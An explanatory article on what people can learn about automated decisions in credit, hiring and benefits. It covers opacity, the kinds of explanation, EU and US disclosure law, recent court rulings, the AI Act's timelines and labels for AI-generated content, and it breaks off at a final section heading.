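# Transparency, labels and explanations: what the public can learn about automated decisions in high-stakes domains

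## What people can ask about an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that a human uses to decide. Lenders use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, welfare agencies to determine who qualifies for benefits, hospitals to suggest diagnoses, and judges to help decide whether to grant bail. These domains are called high-stakes because a wrong decision does serious harm. Lawmakers and regulators have tried to make automated decisions understandable since the 1970s, and their efforts have sped up greatly since the mid-2010s. Their methods include notices that software was involved, published documentation and test results, public lists of the systems that government bodies run, and explanations of individual decisions.

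Not all of this software learns from data. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of automation. An organisation may turn written rules into code, as benefits agencies do with eligibility criteria. It may have a program copy people's past judgements, such as the grades that teachers gave to essays. Or it may have a program search records of past cases for patterns that predict an outcome, and then base decisions on the prediction. Software that doesn't learn can still do great damage. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from a faulty computer system.

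### How a loan application becomes a refusal

Modern credit scoring works by prediction. Suppose Ruth applies to her bank for a loan and gets a letter of refusal. Her bank works like the one in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law. The bank has records of past loans, each listing what happened afterwards and facts known at the time of the application, perhaps the size of the loan, the borrower's savings and the years in their current job. A training program uses four fifths of the records to build a model, in effect a long formula that turns the facts into a risk score. The bank tests the model on the remaining fifth, which the program did not use in training. In the study's scenario, the model classified 81.5 percent of these test cases correctly.

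The last step is to compare the risk score with a threshold. The bank lends when the score is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise. Ruth's score is 0.57, so she gets no loan, but she would have got one if the threshold had been 0.6. The bank's managers choose how much risk to accept, and examining the model that estimates the risk would not explain their choice.

An old-fashioned scorecard assigns points for facts such as owning a home or having spent five years in a job, and Ruth could check it by hand. The model in the study is a random forest, which combines the estimates of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree reaches its estimate through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the loan is above 5,000 or whether she has held her job for two years. Each answer determines the next question, so a large loan may raise the score of someone with a new job and hardly change the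 score of someone with savings. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples that might interact in this way, so a statement such as "income counts for 30 percent" may not hold for every applicant.

### Three sources of opacity

Technical complexity of this kind is only one reason Ruth cannot see how the bank reached its decision. In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished it from two others, secrecy and the reader's lack of expertise.

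The bank, or the firm that sold it the model, may choose to treat the model as a trade secret, and even a small disclosure can reveal part of it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan, which reveals the bank's cut-off. Lenders also worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

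A reader may lack the expertise to understand an explanation. A technical chart of input weights may be accurate and useful to the engineer who ordered it, but Ruth will learn nothing from it if she has never seen one.

A legal duty to disclose, or confidential access for an auditor, can overcome secrecy. Plain language and an adviser on Ruth's side help with her lack of expertise. These remedies do little about complexity. If the bank published every tree in the forest, a trained statistician could recompute Ruth's score exactly and still have no short explanation of why it was 0.57.

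### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency means making information about a system and its use available to others. Explainability is how well someone can account for a system's output in terms that a given person understands. An interpretable model, like the scorecard, is simple enough for a person to follow directly from inputs to output. For the forest, the bank has to use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

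The field uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) ties transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how it made a decision, and interpretability to why it made that decision and what the output means for the user. It is part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute that is now under revision. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) treats explainability as something the system offers and interpretability as what a particular person gets out of it. This version has the advantage of making the recipient part of the definition, a detail a bank leaves out when it only calls its model "explainable".

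A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, and a local explanation accounts for one output. If the bank published an accurate page on the factors it considers, Ruth still would not know why she got 0.57. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, based on their reading of EU law, that before a decision an organisation can only describe how the system works, and that it can give reasons for the decision only afterwards.

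Even a good local explanation may answer a different question from the one Ruth had in mind. Martens and colleagues observe that "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not credit-worthy?" are different questions, because a model can predict well from factors that don't cause default. Suppose that people who moved house recently default more often, and that Ruth's move raised her risk score. Citing the move would explain the model's output accurately, but it wouldn't show that staying put would have made her any better at repaying.

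### Four questions

A person in Ruth's position can ask whether AI was used, how the decision was reached, whether the system is reliable, and whether its use is legitimate.

People often cannot answer even the first question. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, now archived, describes a lawyer whose client, an older person with disabilities, had lost Medicaid-funded home care. The lawyer could not work out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had recently adopted an algorithm to determine eligibility. Notice matters because people cannot ask about a system they do not know exists. But if Ruth's bank adds a line to its letter stating that it used automated processing, she learns only that, and not whether the software decided alone or a loan officer looked at the score first.

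Suppose the bank goes further and tells her that a short credit history and the size of the loan raised her score the most. If the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output, she has an answer to the second question. She can then seek recourse, which means accepting this decision as correct and changing her circumstances to get a better one, perhaps by waiting a year or asking for a smaller loan. Or she can contest the decision as wrong and seek a correction, for instance because the credit history belongs to someone else with the same name. But she cannot infer from the explanation that the model is any good. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. He could give every rejected runner a complete and truthful explanation, even though sneaker colour is a poor basis for choosing runners.

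Reliability means how often, for whom and under what conditions a system's outputs are correct. The figure of 81.5 percent is limited evidence of this. If 80 of every 100 past borrowers repaid, a rule that approved everybody would be right 80 percent of the time. The single figure also combines two very different mistakes, refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who will not. The bank rarely finds out about the first, because the people it refuses never get the chance to repay. NIST advises that test cases should resemble the conditions of real use, and notes that developers may report results separately for different segments of the data. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical. In his view, the statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and one has to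 examine the organisation that uses it. An accuracy figure also describes applicants as a group, so a model that is right 99 times in 100 can still misjudge Ruth if a clerk mistyped her income.

A use is legitimate if it has a lawful basis, a justified purpose, proper authority and a way to challenge it. Accuracy does not supply any of these. A record of everything Ruth bought last year might improve the bank's predictions, but that would not entitle the bank to the record. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, put legitimacy before fairness because whether a system should have power over people at all must be settled before asking how it should exercise that power. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take the same view, and one of their cases shows how easily a dispute about purpose can be mistaken for a technical fault. A US healthcare system used software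 to choose patients for extra care. The developers had it predict costs as a stand-in for need, and because Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other groups, it underestimated how much they would benefit. This is usually described as a poor choice of target, which a better target would fix. But if the healthcare system really wanted to cut costs, the software was serving its purpose and the purpose was the problem, and testing the model could not show which explanation was right.

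A public agency may have a legitimate purpose for automating a benefit and still do it badly. In another case from the Blueprint, a benefits system wrongly denied people payments because of data entry errors and other flaws. These flaws became known only after someone demanded an explanation of the system.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "explanation", which can cover most of these questions. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists six kinds. The "rationale" and "data" explanations address how the organisation reached a decision. "Safety and performance" and much of "fairness" concern reliability. "Responsibility", which covers whom to contact for a human review, and "impact" concern legitimacy. An organisation can therefore explain its system at length and still leave out the part that a particular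 person needed.

### Who is asking

The affected person wants to know about her own case, usually so that she can do something about it. Professional users want different information. In a loan example from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), the loan officer needs to check whether the model's recommendation for an applicant is justified, and reasons in the terms that earlier loan officers used might serve her best. The refused applicant wants to know what in his profile counted against him. Unlike the applicant, the officer can disregard a recommendation that makes no sense to her.

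A single explanation is less useful to a regulator. Every letter the bank sends could give the true reasons for its decision while the bank refuses one group far more often than another with the same repayment record, and only the results for thousands of applicants would show this. Regulators and auditors can often demand documents and data that the bank would never give Ruth. Tomsett and colleagues go through the roles in a loan application and distinguish these examiners from the staff who operate the system and the senior people who set the lending policy. They also include the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model, and who may not know it exists.

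The general public is easy to overlook. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports a common list of audiences for explanations: developers, business owners, decision-makers, people affected and regulators. The list does not include ordinary citizens. But voters, journalists and people who may apply for a loan have an interest in knowing which institutions use such systems, whether the systems work, and whether anyone should be using them. Knowing why Ruth was refused would not help them much, and those reasons are private to her.

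### From credit letters to regulation

Credit was the first field where people demanded reasons for decisions made with statistical models. Scoring algorithms existed by the 1950s, and the scoring company FICO dates from 1956, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*. The algorithms gradually took over work that human underwriters had done by judgement. In 1974 the United States outlawed certain kinds of discrimination in lending, and two years later US Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) gave refused applicants a right to a statement containing "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Congress knew that some of those reasons would come from a formula, since the same law sets conditions for any "empirically derived credit system" that considers age. The law also separated local explanations, which cover a single decision,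 from global ones, which cover the system as a whole, decades before those terms were used this way. A refused applicant gets the reasons for her own refusal by letter, while the lender's general credit standards can still be sought through ordinary discovery in a lawsuit or agency proceeding.

Computer scientists came to explanation by a different route. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could show which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. That became much harder once programs learned their own rules from data. The abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but it caught on only when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it. DARPA formulated its programme in 2015, started it in May 2017 and ended it in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable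 Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. The intended user was someone who works with the system, such as an intelligence analyst sifting its recommendations or an operator directing an autonomous vehicle. The programme measured success by that user's satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance at the task. It was not designed for people who are subject to a system's decisions and whose interests are opposed to its owner's.

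The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the phrase about obtaining an explanation of the decision reached appears only in its non-binding preamble. Lawyers argued for years over how much this entitles people to know, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-reference firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The AI Act of 2024 is more direct. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, Article 86 lets a person affected by certain high-risk systems ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were. Those are the first two of Ruth's questions. Other provisions cover whether the system is reliable and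 whether the deployer should be using it.

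## What the law requires organisations to disclose and explain

To learn anything about an automated decision, a person has to find a law that requires someone to tell her, and several laws may apply to the same decision. Each legal duty specifies what event triggers it, which organisation must provide the information, who receives it, what it must contain and when the duty takes effect. A duty that seems broad may apply only in narrow circumstances, or may require disclosure to someone other than the person affected. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require developers to disclose how accurate their high-risk systems are, but only to the organisations that use them.

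### Notice and access under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers software that processes personal data, whether the software learned its rules or a programmer wrote them. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

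Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data from a person must tell her at that time if it makes automated decisions of this kind. Article 14 imposes a similar duty on an organisation that got her data elsewhere, as a credit agency usually does. Article 15 lets her request the information herself, before or after a decision, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. All three articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to an account of the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

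### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would effectively create a "right to explanation", allowing people to ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that Article 22's list of required safeguards does not include an explanation, which appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 can only require a general description of the system, because they apply when an organisation obtains the data, before it has decided anything. Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and Wachter and her colleagues concluded that it should mean the same thing there.

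Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person receiving it can use it, above all to contest a decision. The main disagreement was over whether to interpret Article 15 by its wording and drafting history or by its purpose.

Many scholars also doubted that the right would be much use even if it existed. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes, Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer at Ruth's bank looks at her score before signing the refusal, the bank can say that a human decided. European data protection authorities tried to limit this loophole in guidelines finalised in 2018, under which token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22.

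### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice first had to rule on what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank an unfavourable assessment of a loan applicant, and the bank had refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the assessment, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

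The Court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would owe one it could not give because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. After the ruling, the agency owes an explanation as well, but the Court did not say what it has to contain.

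### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused the contract to a woman, CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from explaining further. The information it did send suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the automated assessment.

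An administrative court ruled against the agency on 23 October 2019. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the City of Vienna held that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new. She went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert said CK should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

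The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. Like Selbst and Powles, the Court argued mainly from the right's purpose, reasoning that people cannot effectively respond to or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It also relied on recital 71, which Wachter and her colleagues had set aside as non-binding. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise, intelligible and easily accessible.

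The Court held that an organisation does not meet this standard by providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not make sense of either. It also did not accept complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, a national court might find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

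Ruth's bank might therefore comply by telling her that it used her income, savings, loan size and years in her job, that it refuses applicants with a risk score of 0.5 or more, and that a loan one-third smaller would have brought her score below 0.5. It would not have to send her the hundreds of decision trees in its model.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation that reads well but does not match the calculation breaks the law. If the phone operator received a profile that differed from the result reported to CK, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at that profile. CK has limited means to check whether an explanation is true. She can ask for the data that the agency holds on her, to see whether they are correct, and for the credit profile that it sent to the operator. But she has no automatic right to see the comparison scores that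 the expert had asked for, because they are other people's data.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet could cite an Austrian statute that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a member state cannot decide in advance that secrecy outweighs access. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also repeated the warning in the GDPR's preamble that secrecy should not lead to a refusal of all information.

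This takes the decision away from the organisation, which is an improvement on SCHUFA deciding for itself what to keep secret. But the procedure depends on the quality of the authority or court that applies it, and someone there needs the time and skill to examine a scoring model. It is also slow. More than five years passed between the first judgment in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

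The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the way it blocked drivers' accounts, the largest fine for automated decisions so far. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked with the Dutch on the case, traces it to a complaint filed in 2020 by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software deactivated accounts temporarily when it flagged suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customer ratings were low. The Dutch authority classed these deactivations as automated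 decisions because no human took part in them. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money on the platform.

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for automatically blocking drivers from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Only a €1.2 billion fine on Meta has been larger under the GDPR, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber called its fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews, and announced an appeal.

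The CNIL describes Uber's offence as making the decisions automatically, although Sterling adds that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, in a separate decision of December 2023. That was about one eightieth of the fine in this case.

### Consumer credit: explanation without "solely"

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has given European borrowers rights whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment does not rely solely on that processing. Borrowers can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the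 lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

Under this rule, Ruth is entitled to an explanation even if a loan officer glances at her score. She can ask her bank for it, even if the bank bought the score from an agency. But the details depend on how her country has implemented the directive in national law. The right is also limited to consumer credit. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, and it wouldn't cover a phone contract like CK's.

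### Four duties in the AI Act

The AI Act covers a narrower range of software than the GDPR. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which generally excludes programs that only apply rules written by officials. Its strictest provisions concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, granting or withdrawing public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and helping judges apply the law. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

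Article 13 requires the provider, which develops a high-risk system, to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits. The person the deployer assesses receives nothing under this article, though she may benefit indirectly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a standard document that the provider would supply under Article 13 and that the deployer could later use to write an explanation for an affected person.

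Such a document would help because deployers often know little about the systems they have bought. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information passes along the chain for a hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model. The model's developer informs the firm that builds the tool, the firm informs the human resources department, and the department informs job applicants. If the developer leaves something out, the department cannot explain it to a rejected applicant.

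Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system on them. The article does not require the deployer to say how the system reached its output or how often it is right.

Article 50 requires other notices, whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and inform people subjected to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of these notices would tell Ruth that a model had scored her loan application,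 because she never interacts with the model and its score is not content that needs a mark.

Article 86 comes closest to what she wants. It gives her the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the article does not contain the word "solely", it also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

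Article 86 has considerable exceptions. It leaves out safety components of critical infrastructure, and EU or national law may add further exemptions. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so a patient cannot use it to ask about a diagnosis from a system that is high-risk only as part of a medical device. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little for consumer loans after *Dun & Bradstreet* and the Consumer Credit Directive. AlgoSoc argues that it may remain secondary to the GDPR right. It should matter more in hiring, education and public benefits, where people often rely on a system's recommendation but do not leave the whole decision to it.

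How much detail the deployer must give is also uncertain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that legislators added Article 86 late in the drafting. It argues, using credit scoring as its example, that existing methods of generating explanations are inadequate and that courts should read "explanation" broadly.

### What applies now

All four articles were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), entered into force and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26(11). Both articles now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and Article 13 applies to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. In the amending law's preamble, the European Union gives as reasons for the delay that technical standards and national authorities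 were not ready on time.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Providers of content generators that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

The new start date of December 2027 will change nothing for many existing systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before then, the Act will apply to the companies that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards (revised Article 111(2), in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A bank that makes no significant change to its scoring model could therefore go years without having to tell applicants about it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

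### Is Article 86 in force?

It is less clear when the right in Article 86 took effect, but it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The article belongs to Chapter IX, which the amending law did not postpone, and its wording is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. White & Case likewise describe the delay as limited to Chapter III. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026.

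The case for a later date rests on the phrase "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6 determines which listed systems count as high-risk, since it exempts those that pose no significant risk, and it is in the postponed part of Chapter III. If no listed system legally counts as high-risk until that part applies, nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. Article 111(2) seems to support this, because every system now in use was on the market before that date. But such a literal reading of Article 111(2) would also suspend the duty to tell people when emotion recognition is used, since emotion recognition is on the high-risk list too, and Goodwin treats that duty as already binding.

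Article 86 has probably applied formally since August 2026, but a person who invokes it before December 2027 may well lose. She may also have trouble finding anyone to complain to. Complaints under the Act go to national market surveillance authorities, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that, as of that summer, only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their contact points. For now, she has a stronger claim under the GDPR, and also under consumer credit law if she was applying for a loan.

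### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but for about fifty years its lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

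The lender must give the reasons it actually used, even if the applicant may not see what they have to do with repaying a loan. For example, according to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that counted the age of an applicant's car against her has to say so. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. An American applicant may therefore get reasons without asking for them, but the lender need not tell her what change would have led to a different result.

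In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty, and that they may not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it is not the true one. The bureau can easily revoke such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects in May 2025. Lenders must comply with the Act and Regulation B even if the guidance is withdrawn.

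Some states also regulate automated decisions outside credit. California's privacy agency has issued rules for businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must notify people before using the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain the technology's logic and that person's outcome to anyone who asks. The privacy law behind the rules exempts data that banks collect under federal financial privacy law, so the rules will not cover many loan applications.

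Colorado passed a broader act in 2024, which would have required deployers to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, and the state then moved to replace it with a narrower law. Anyone relying on it will need to check the current text.

### Australia's privacy policies

From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by its Privacy Act to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such a decision. The policy must state what kinds of personal information these programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone, and which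 kinds they help with. Someone refused a loan can learn from the policy that her lender uses software for loan decisions, but the new duty does not entitle her to reasons for her own refusal.

The table sets the duties side by side.

| Duty | Trigger | Who owes it | Who receives it | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Obtaining personal data for solely automated, significant decisions | Organisation that controls the data | Person the data describe | Existence, logic and consequences of the automated decisions | May 2018 |
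| GDPR, Article 15 | Request about such a decision | Organisation that controls the data, including a credit agency whose score others draw on strongly | Person who asks | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Request, where a credit assessment involves automated processing | Lender | Consumer | Explanation of the assessment, and human review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
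| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, accuracy, known limits | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Use of an Annex III system in decisions about people | Deployer | Person subject to the system | The fact that the deployer is using it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction, synthetic content, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Provider or deployer, depending on the case | People who meet the system or its content | Notice or mark | 2 August 2026; marks from older generators, 2 December 2026 |
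| AI Act, Article 86 | Request after a significant decision based on an Annex III system | Deployer | Affected person | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; enforceability before 2 December 2027 doubtful |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit | Lender | Applicant | Specific principal reasons | 1970s |
| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Business | Consumer | Advance notice; logic and outcome on request | 1 January 2027 |
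| Australian Privacy Act | Program that makes, or substantially helps make, a significant decision | Organisation covered by the Act | General public | Kinds of data and decisions, in the privacy policy | 10 December 2026 |

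## Notices and labels that say AI was used

An organisation can meet several of these duties with one sentence stating that it used AI. That sentence answers the first of Ruth's four questions, but readers may think it answers the other three as well.

### Four kinds of label

When Ruth opens the chat window on her bank's website, she may see a notice that she is talking to a machine. In the EU, the provider has to build this notice into the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explain when the notice is needed but let the provider choose a suitable form. Ruth learns from it only that no person is writing the replies. If the notice were missing, asking for a human might not reveal the chatbot, because a good one can pass for an employee. Only the company's records would show for certain whether a person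 wrote the replies.

A notice about a decision comes from the deployer, in Ruth's case the bank, and says only that a system took part. Ruth cannot check this from the letter, which would look the same if a loan officer had done all the work. To check, she would have to request her data, or a regulator or court would have to look at the bank's files.

Outsiders can sometimes check a mark on AI-generated content themselves. The company that makes an image generator can hide a signal in every picture, and anyone with the right detector can look for it. The person who publishes the picture may also add a visible label. Both the signal and the label are claims about how the picture was made.

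The fourth kind is a warning attached to a score. Whoever passes the score on, such as an agency preparing a report for a judge, states the score's limits. Such a warning does concern reliability, and a reader can compare it with published studies of the system, if there are any.

### Marking generated content in the EU

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, describes how companies can meet the AI Act's rules on such content. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code's measures to show that they comply, while others must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, about half of them small and new companies. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

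The first part of the code is for providers and covers marks that machines can read. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, describes the main techniques. One is metadata, a record that the provider signs digitally, timestamps and attaches to the file. A program can use the signature to verify who made the record and whether anyone has altered it since, but a screenshot of the picture won't include the record. A watermark avoids this problem because it is part of the content, for instance slight changes to the pixels that people don't notice, although heavy editing may still destroy it. Providers can also keep logs or digital fingerprints of what their systems produce and compare a suspicious file with them. Google supports its own SynthID watermark and C2PA, an industry standard for metadata (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

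The second part applies to deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They have to add a label that people can see or, where that is impossible, hear. The EU offers three icons for this. According to PPC Land, a basic icon discloses that AI was involved, a second marks content that AI made entirely without human editorial control, and a third marks human work altered with AI. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the Commission's user tests recognised the basic icon better when text accompanied it. A detector may find a watermark in a picture, but it cannot confirm that nobody exercised editorial control, so readers have to trust the label on that point.

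Much AI-generated content will carry no label even if everyone obeys the law. Text needs none if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The law firm COBALT notes that providers do not have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, finds that the code leaves important questions open about content that spreads through social media. People who make deepfakes to deceive have a strong incentive to use a tool that adds no mark.

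### Why a label is not evidence of quality

Suppose two banks use software to assess loans. One bank's model misjudges 5 applicants in 100, and the other's misjudges 40. Both banks must send the same notice, because the duty depends on whether they use a system, not how well it works. The notice therefore doesn't help an applicant judge the model's accuracy, since either bank would have sent it.

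A notice that AI was used also doesn't show whether the system is fair. A bank that treats equally creditworthy men and women alike would send the same notice as one that refuses the women more often. Nor does the notice show whether the system is lawful. A bank that unlawfully bought its customers' shopping records could still truthfully announce that it uses an automated system. The European Commission's *Recital 137*, part of the preamble to the AI Act, says that compliance with the transparency duties should not be taken to mean that the use of a system, or its output, is lawful.

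A reader who already knows something about such systems can still learn from a label. If Ruth knew that credit models usually make fewer mistakes than loan officers, she might be glad to hear that her bank uses one. But she would be relying on what she knew about the average model, and she could not learn from the notice whether her bank's model was better or worse than that. Similarly, an AI label on a picture of a flooded street is good evidence that no camera recorded the scene, but the street may still have flooded.

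### A secret score with five warnings

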